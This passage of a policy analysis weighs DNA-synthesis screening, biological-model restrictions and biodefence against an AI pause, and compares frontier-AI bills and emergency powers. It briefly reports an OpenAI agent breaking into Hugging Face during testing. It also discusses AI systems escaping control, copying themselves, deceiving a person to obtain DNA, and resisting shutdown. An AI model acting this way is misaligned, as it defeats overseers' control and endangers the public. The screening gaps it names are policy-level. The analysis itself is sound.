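A supporter of an AI pause can argue from this history that officials can act without an agreed probability or a prior disaster, and that a halt can give them time to write better rules. An opponent can answer that the halts of 1974 and 2014 were narrow, required little sacrifice, and were replaced by rules that let most of the work resume. The history is a better precedent for halting a few especially dangerous kinds of AI work than for halting all frontier development. But graded rules succeeded after Asilomar because biologists could match the containment to the hazard. The supporter can reply that nobody yet knows how to adequately contain an AI system more capable than its developers.

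## Measures aimed only at the biological route

The fifth premise of the argument is that no less drastic measure would work as well as a halt. If the harm is an engineered pandemic, governments can instead control who gets synthetic DNA, restrict the few AI models that could help design a dangerous virus, and prepare to detect an outbreak and treat the sick. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected safeguards on AI models and DNA orders to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, but they assumed a screening law that Congress has not passed.

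### How companies check DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, considers this step the best point to stop an attack, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA or RNA.

In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. Both checks lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. They may also reduce the number of people who try, particularly if suppliers keep records that would let investigators trace a pathogen to its buyer.

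No American law requires every supplier to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members follow a common screening protocol. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the arrangement largely an honour system. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that a supplier that skips the checks may win orders that a careful one delays or refuses. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

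An attacker can choose the supplier, so the share of suppliers that screen matters more than the share of orders screened. About four companies control much of the bulk market and could screen most of the world's orders while many small suppliers checked nothing. IFP estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has adopted a similar target for 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax.

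If suppliers met both targets and an attacker chose one at random, the chance of a refusal would be about 72% (0.8 × 0.9). But an attacker who could try five suppliers without consequences would have an 81% chance of finding one that filled the order (1 − 0.72^5). Screening at this level therefore depends on suppliers reporting suspicious orders and on the police following them up. It would not stop an attacker who knew which suppliers to avoid.

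Screening is cheap compared with a halt. Free software can do the first check, and the larger expense is skilled staff to review the orders it flags. Hovde and colleagues, who favour a mandate, heard from suppliers and scientists that their biggest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough. They also cite an analysis for Britain that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on guesses about very rare attacks, but screening would still be worth its cost if the benefits were only a third as large.

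### The open letter and the Senate bill

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined biologists, former security officials and DNA companies in asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) reproduces their letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise. Those who signed include Sayash Kapoor, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and Tristan Harris, who helped write the essay comparing AI to an unsafe aeroplane. The signatories could agree because, in their words, the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They called the evidence about the present danger "genuinely mixed".

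The AI executives had little to lose by signing, since the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers. The suppliers' support is more telling. Gammack signed, as did Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, one of the largest suppliers. But they have a commercial motive, because a mandate would bind competitors that now save money by not screening.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, had already introduced a screening mandate in January, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone, including foreign suppliers, who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making them, to people in the United States.

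The bill would also create a confidential system for comparing suspicious orders, to catch customers who split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. To limit delays for ordinary research, it would let suppliers offer faster review to universities with a good record, and it would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. It does not include the record-keeping duty that the letter's signatories later asked for, and it provides no money for enforcement.

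The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 January, and it was still pending in mid-November. A House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). That committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, wants Congress to target bioterrorism instead of slowing AI.

The full House passed a weaker measure on 20 July, *An Act To amend the Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* (2026). The House Science Committee's summary of the bill, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. The letter had asked Congress to act during the current session. Any bill that does not become law before the next Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

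### The White House policy of 5 November

The White House acted first, fifteen months after its own deadline. Its new policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' statements that they were screening. The policy is much stricter than the framework but covers fewer buyers than the Senate bill would.

| | Cotton–Klobuchar bill | White House policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must use approved suppliers |
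| Shortest sequence to screen | Commerce Department would decide | 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA or RNA) |
| Testing | Audits and random tests with fake suspicious orders | A federal standards agency, NIST, verifies screening systems and tests suppliers |
| Records | No requirement | At least eight years |
| Penalties | Up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company, plus court orders | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility |
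| Status | In committee since 29 January 2026 | Takes full effect in October 2027 |

In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praises the policy's treatment of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must generally refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

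But the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and a lone attacker probably has no federal grant that could be withdrawn. Some suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because that is simpler than separating them, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports other gaps that biologists found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that attackers could order fragments shorter than the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use. Gronvall adds that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without having it made from scratch. Both still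 support screening, and Esvelt expects the policy to make misuse harder.

Suppliers abroad are also a problem. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hovde and colleagues report that in January 2026 only one Chinese company had declared that it complied with the American framework, although others said they screened orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign companies want to sell to American customers. This would work better under the Senate bill, which covers the whole market.

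Europe is considering the same choice. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which Sentinel Bio commissioned, compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and a mandate for every supplier. The United States now has conditions on research funding.

### Restricting a few biological AI models

A chatbot can explain laboratory work to a beginner, while biological AI models, trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, mostly help experts. Future ones might help design a virus worse than any in nature. Biological models could therefore make a skilled attacker more likely to succeed and an attack deadlier. Only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

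Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that only a narrow group of these models needs oversight. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, made five recommendations:

- Congress should authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI, to define which biological models are dangerous and to update the definition at least every six months.
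- Congress should fund CAISI to track what chatbots, AI agents and automated laboratories can do in biology.
- The White House science office should set rules for access to the most sensitive biological data.
- NIH should make clear when a human expert must review a pathogen or toxin designed with AI.
- Congress should require screening of all synthetic DNA orders.

The third recommendation, to control access to data, could prevent a dangerous model from existing, because developers could not train it on data they could not obtain. Pannu means new data that link genetic changes in a pandemic pathogen to effects such as faster spread. Pannu and colleagues have proposed five levels of protection that would leave most biological data open. But the controls would have to be in place before publication, because nobody can retrieve data that people have already copied.

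Pannu gives no budget. The government would pay for testing, some developers would release their models later or keep them private, and some researchers would need permission to use data. These burdens should be small if the definition stays narrow, but keeping it narrow may be difficult because a model that can design a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy might also help design one that evades immunity from vaccines.

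Neither recent federal policy fills this gap. The July 2026 research policy exempts most purely computational work. CRS notes that the November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

Governments could also decide now what evidence would lead them to impose stricter rules. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, bases this proposal on his experience with bird flu. In 2023 the virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They found no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

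Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, proposes three such triggers for AI and pairs each with an action:

- If somebody without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to take an expert's judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory, developers should add watermarks and tracing tools to biological design software.
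- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, governments should expand screening at DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

Triggers determine when other measures begin. They cost little until then, but they do not reduce the risk themselves. Panjabi's pairs of triggers and actions are also less clear than his bird flu example, because governments may have to take some of the actions before they can notice the triggers. Without tracing tools, for instance, they might be unable to tell that AI had designed a sequence.

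A government could make the third trigger more precise by tying it to the repeat trials that Righetti proposes and committing to act if, say, 25% of beginners with AI succeeded but only 5% of those without it did.

A supporter of a halt could accept this approach and call for a pause if a trial detects the danger. Scher and colleagues' objection to waiting would still apply, because the model would already exist by then. The objection is strongest for models that anyone can download, since a company can still restrict a model it runs on its own computers.

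### Detecting and treating an outbreak

Other measures would work after a pathogen had escaped. Early detection and protective equipment reduce the chance that an outbreak spreads, while vaccines and prepared hospitals reduce deaths. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals because screening is only one of many tools.

Britain is already investing in several of these. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes a new vaccine factory that uses mRNA, the technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines, and a system that reports biological incidents in real time. Britain is also testing samples from patients and wastewater by sequencing all the genetic material in them, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Its new pandemic preparedness strategy has about £1 billion in funding, or roughly £15 per resident.

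Better biodefence costs more than screening DNA orders. Shulman and Thornley use an estimate that monitoring American wastewater alone could cost about $10.4 billion a year. But biodefence also protects people from natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, which a halt to AI would not prevent. AI could also make biodefence more effective. Pannu suggests using AI to combine wastewater data with search queries and readings from wearable devices, and to design better filters for respirators. Companies may have too little commercial incentive to do this work, so Pannu wants the government to consider paying for it.

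### If screening fails once

One objection to relying on screening is that, as ChinaTalk argues, a system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds a gap. AI may create new gaps, since most screening looks for similarities to known pathogens and toxins. According to CRS, NIST has warned that current tools could miss dangerous sequences designed by AI.

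A single failure at a DNA supplier does not make a pandemic inevitable, because the attacker must still make a working virus and release it without getting caught, and the virus must spread. A measure can also be worth having even if it eventually fails. If it halves the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one epidemic in 50 years falls from 39% to 22%. The objection that a single failure is enough to defeat a measure would also count against a halt, since one country could secretly train a dangerous model.

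Weak enforcement is the more immediate problem. An earlier federal standard was due to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if they did not resemble a known threat. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the promised guidance, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The White House replaced the framework in November. NIST must now write the new standards and test suppliers, but NTI notes that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". A future president could also revise the policy. A law would be harder to reverse, but it would also need funding.

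None of these measures does much about loss of control, the main reason Scher and colleagues give for a halt. An AI that tried to kill people with a virus would still need someone to make the DNA, so screening might stop it, unless it deceived or paid a person with a legitimate account. Better vaccines would help too. But neither would help against an AI that took over computer networks or conventional weapons.

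### How the layers combine

Each of these measures would let some attacks through, but together they could stop most of them, because each one reduces the risk that the others leave. In Righetti's model, an AI that helps people make viruses leads to 14,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose that screening halves the chance of a successful attack, that safeguards on AI models halve it again, and that better detection and vaccines cut deaths by a quarter. These three effects are invented, but if all of them hold, expected deaths fall by 81%:

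14,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 2,625 a year.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that an attacker who gets past one is no more likely than others to get past the next. But a skilled and patient attacker might evade both screening and model safeguards. Suppose such attackers account for 40% of the risk and neither measure ever stops them. To halve the overall risk on its own, each measure must then stop five-sixths of the attacks by everyone else. Together the two would leave about 42% of the risk (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 × 1/6) instead of 25%, and expected deaths would be about 4,375 a year.

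The layers also reduce the number of lives a halt would save. Righetti's model has about 2,000 expected deaths a year without the dangerous AI, so a halt that prevented that AI would save 12,000 lives a year if governments did nothing else. But screening and better biodefence would also lower the 2,000 to 750 (2,000 × 0.5 × 0.75). With those measures in place, the halt would save only 1,875 lives a year if the layers are independent, or 3,625 if the same attackers evade both.

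Premise 5 is therefore still strictly true in this example, since the halt prevents deaths that the narrower measures do not. But at $11.8 million a life, preventing those deaths is worth between $22 billion and $43 billion a year worldwide, and the halt would have to cost less than that to be worth adding for the pandemic risk alone.

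## How bills turn catastrophic risk into legal tests

In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. He was promoting a bill that would make major AI developers devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and let outsiders verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The bill's percentage does not represent a level of risk.

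The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, define a harm, describe in words how likely or how close it must be, and set out what officials may do about it. None of them sets a maximum probability of disaster. A regulator could not apply such a limit without a reliable way to measure the probability, and nobody has one.

### The laws already enacted

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or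 evade the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers both an engineered pandemic and a loss of control.

It also covers much smaller events. Fifty people are one 160-millionth of the world's population. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that an AI-driven event of roughly this scale was more likely than not by 2050. A law that banned any technology likely to cause a catastrophe of this size might have to ban frontier AI based on that forecast alone.

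SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what companies have to write about. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous. The company chooses those thresholds itself. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law bans nothing and gives no official the power to stop a model. Techopedia's *California's SB 53* points out that the law leaves out the heavy liability and "kill switch" of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

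The law applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer quoted by Techopedia, thinks such thresholds may already be outdated, and cites DeepSeek-R1 as evidence. R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a twenty-fifth of California's threshold.

New York's legislature passed a stronger test in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the act's text with that of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The version she signed also focuses on transparency, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

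Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside audits. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest framework in the country at that point. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework.

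The EU's AI Act comes closest to using a probability. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which resembles expected loss, but it sets no limit on the result. It treats a risk as systemic if it arises from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it includes many harms that are not catastrophes.

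The Act presumes that a model creates such risks if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to The Framework Newsletter (2026). If an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the European Commission can tell the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which California's law does not provide for.

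### Federal bills, from a kill switch to a ban

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The bills before it differ mainly in what they would let the government stop and how much evidence officials would need.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would apply after something has gone wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

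Lieu and Moran's bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. If regulators treated each new model as a separate system, a newly released one would not be covered until it had a year of sales. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company keeps to itself. It was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

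The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced the same day by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate developers before an incident. They would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of review, says the standard for both developers and verifiers is "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Verifiers would need a federal licence and could lose it if their work proved unsound. Their reviews would go further than the audits in Illinois, because a verifier could fail a company for an inadequate plan.

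The act would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The secretary would first have to find that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the bill text quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the power covers development and internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach.

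As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, so it would replace much of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan has since been revising it, and her outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

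In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof of these precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products. The senators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a release. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. This matters because a court could decide that a company is reasonable if it does what its competitors do, even if all of them are taking a large risk. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported in September that the senators might introduce the bill within a week. In October,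 Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) described it as a long way from a deal.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they may release one unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call MONITOR's approach a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the independent organisations that test the models. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

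An earlier Senate bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, also proposed compulsory testing before release. The Department of Energy would run the tests for every developer above a threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The stated purpose of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is to give Congress test data on which to base later regulation. Collecting data is a sensible response to the doubts about the 10%, although tests of a model's abilities would measure only one of the factors that determine the risk.

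### A limit on how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act goes further than MONITOR because it would regulate how companies develop AI as well as what they release. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards, both before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

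The draft would also let CAISI, the federal body that tests AI, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight too. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. Officials could check whether a company used more than 15% of its computing power for capability research, the cap that Larsen and Dean proposed. To limit the growth of capabilities, officials would need a reliable way to measure them, and high scores on the virology test were a poor guide to how much AI helped beginners in a laboratory. Either limit could amount to a pause if it were low enough. Congress would then be leaving the decision to pause to a regulator, which could adjust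 the limit as the evidence changed but might face heavy pressure from companies.

The draft makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability gives a company a reason to consider the losses it might cause, but only up to the amount it can pay, and no company could pay anyone after human extinction. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in a 2026 funding round. A company worth that much could pay for about 76,000 deaths at $11.8 million a life, fewer than the 100,000 in the epidemic case, so it would have the same financial incentive to prevent that epidemic as one ten times as deadly.

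### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

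The pause would apply without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous. The permanent ban would rely on a definition of superintelligence instead of an evidence test, and the sponsors have already changed that definition. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which existing models arguably do. The definition in the release that accompanied the bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

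According to Crowell & Moring, the definition has other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agent has already broken into secured systems at Hugging Face. If any one of these criteria were enough to meet the definition, the permanent ban would cover existing systems.

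A ban on developing superintelligence also requires somebody to know in advance which training run would produce it, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably know this. The pause reduces this problem by stopping advanced development in general, but it also stops models that would have been safe. Like the 2014 pause on virus research, it would end once the government had rules in place.

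The bill also covers the pandemic version of the argument. Casar says it would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons. This provision is separate from the ban on superintelligence, so Congress could adopt it on its own.

Two related proposals would also stop development until Congress or regulators acted. In March 2026 Sanders introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The moratorium would last until a law protected the public from the dangers of AI, but developers could still train models in existing data centres. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

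The table compares the six main federal proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Harm covered | Evidence required | Who decides | Power to stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | An incident outside testing | Homeland Security | Slow or shut down a system | In House committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | A finding that the risk is imminent | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | In House committee, under revision |
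| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | The greatest risks from AI models | Lack of reasonable precautions, not yet defined | Commerce secretary, perhaps with a court | Block a release | Not introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers from advanced models | Developer must obtain approval | New Commerce regulator | Refuse a release | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangers from frontier models | Failure to meet federal standards, or "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Commerce secretary and CAISI | Block internal use or release, limit growth | Discussion draft, 2 December |
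| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and other dangerous capabilities | None for the pause; meeting the definition for the ban | Congress, then a new department | Pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence | Introduced 23 September |

### Licensing without a statute

While Congress debated these powers, the Trump administration was already using some of its own. It had come to office opposed to the Biden administration's approach to AI safety, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes Trump's policy as removing obstacles to AI innovation. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in which two members of Congress introduce their own bill.

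On 12 June Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

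Together, the order and the export controls work much like a licence. A company may legally refuse the review, but the government can take a model off the market for weeks, so the company has a strong reason to obtain approval before a release. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise this arrangement.

A statutory licence would normally come with public criteria and a way to appeal. In July the White House shared draft standards with the leading AI companies but had not published them by the end of the month, so outsiders could not tell what harm the government was trying to prevent or how likely that harm had to be. Without published standards, officials can act on a new danger before Congress has defined it, but they can also use the same powers against a company they dislike. Anthropic has some reason to worry about that, because the administration banned it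 from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The administration also backed an agreement on AI safety principles that Trump called "morally binding". MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes Schiff's objection that companies can't police themselves because there is "too much profit motive" and too great a collective action problem. Companies would have more reason to comply with the agreement if they expected the government to use export controls against anyone who broke it, but the obligation would then not be purely moral.

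Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate AI companies. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A future president could use the existing powers very differently or not use them.

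### Waiting until danger is imminent

Several of the bills let the government stop a model in an emergency. The most demanding test is in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

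An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend it. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

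Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading AI companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to revise the part that would override state laws. In November Amodei proposed much stronger legislation. Common Dreams reports that his proposal would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

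Supporters of an imminence test can argue that it stops officials from shutting down a valuable product on a guess or to punish a company. The test also resembles the ordinary rule for emergency powers, which lets the government skip its usual procedures only when there is no time for them. If a danger is years away, regulators have time to study it and write rules.

This argument fails when a risk is always present but never clearly imminent. In the epidemic case, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or about 1 in 4,300 each week. If a 10% chance of extinction is spread evenly over a decade, the weekly chance is about 1 in 4,900. A judge might never find either disaster imminent, although the expected loss is 23 deaths a week in the epidemic case and 1.6 million in the extinction case.

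Under the FRONTIER Act, a lot depends on whether "imminent" describes the risk or the catastrophe. The commerce secretary could argue that a model creates an imminent catastrophic risk as soon as terrorists can use it, even if no attack is near. A company would reply that the catastrophe itself has to be near. Congress could settle this by defining "imminent", and that choice might matter more than the Act's threshold for deaths.

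Even when a disaster is close, an emergency order helps only if officials are warned early enough to decide what to do and stop the model. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. If the Kill Switch Act covered such an incident, a company could then take up to 15 days to report it. These delays might be acceptable after a limited cyberattack but could be far too long if an AI were copying itself across the internet. An order also would not contain a virus that somebody had already released.

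Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The EU's test offers one way to do this because it requires serious and substantiated concern, which sets how strong the evidence must be but not how soon the harm must be expected. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI greatly raised the beginners' success rate, that would be strong evidence that a model gives dangerous help, even though it would not show that anyone was about to attack.

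A better test might also require less certainty when the possible harm is larger. Suppose suspending a model costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster. At $11.8 million a life, preventing 51 deaths is worth about $600 million, so the suspension is too expensive even if those deaths are certain. Preventing an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people, the toll implied by Righetti's estimates, is worth about $16.5 trillion, so the suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the epidemic is above 1 in 16,500. The $1 billion is invented, and suspending one model would prevent much less if a rival's model gave the same help. But a law that requires the same degree of imminence for both disasters will either stop models over small risks or allow some very large ones.

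### Acting before anyone can show the danger

A standing ban does not depend on anyone noticing the danger in time, which is its main advantage if a superintelligence could hide its intentions or cause irreversible harm within hours. Unlike extinction, a mistaken ban is reversible, because Congress can repeal it. Some people inside AI companies accept this reasoning, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill by Sanders and Casar. He said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

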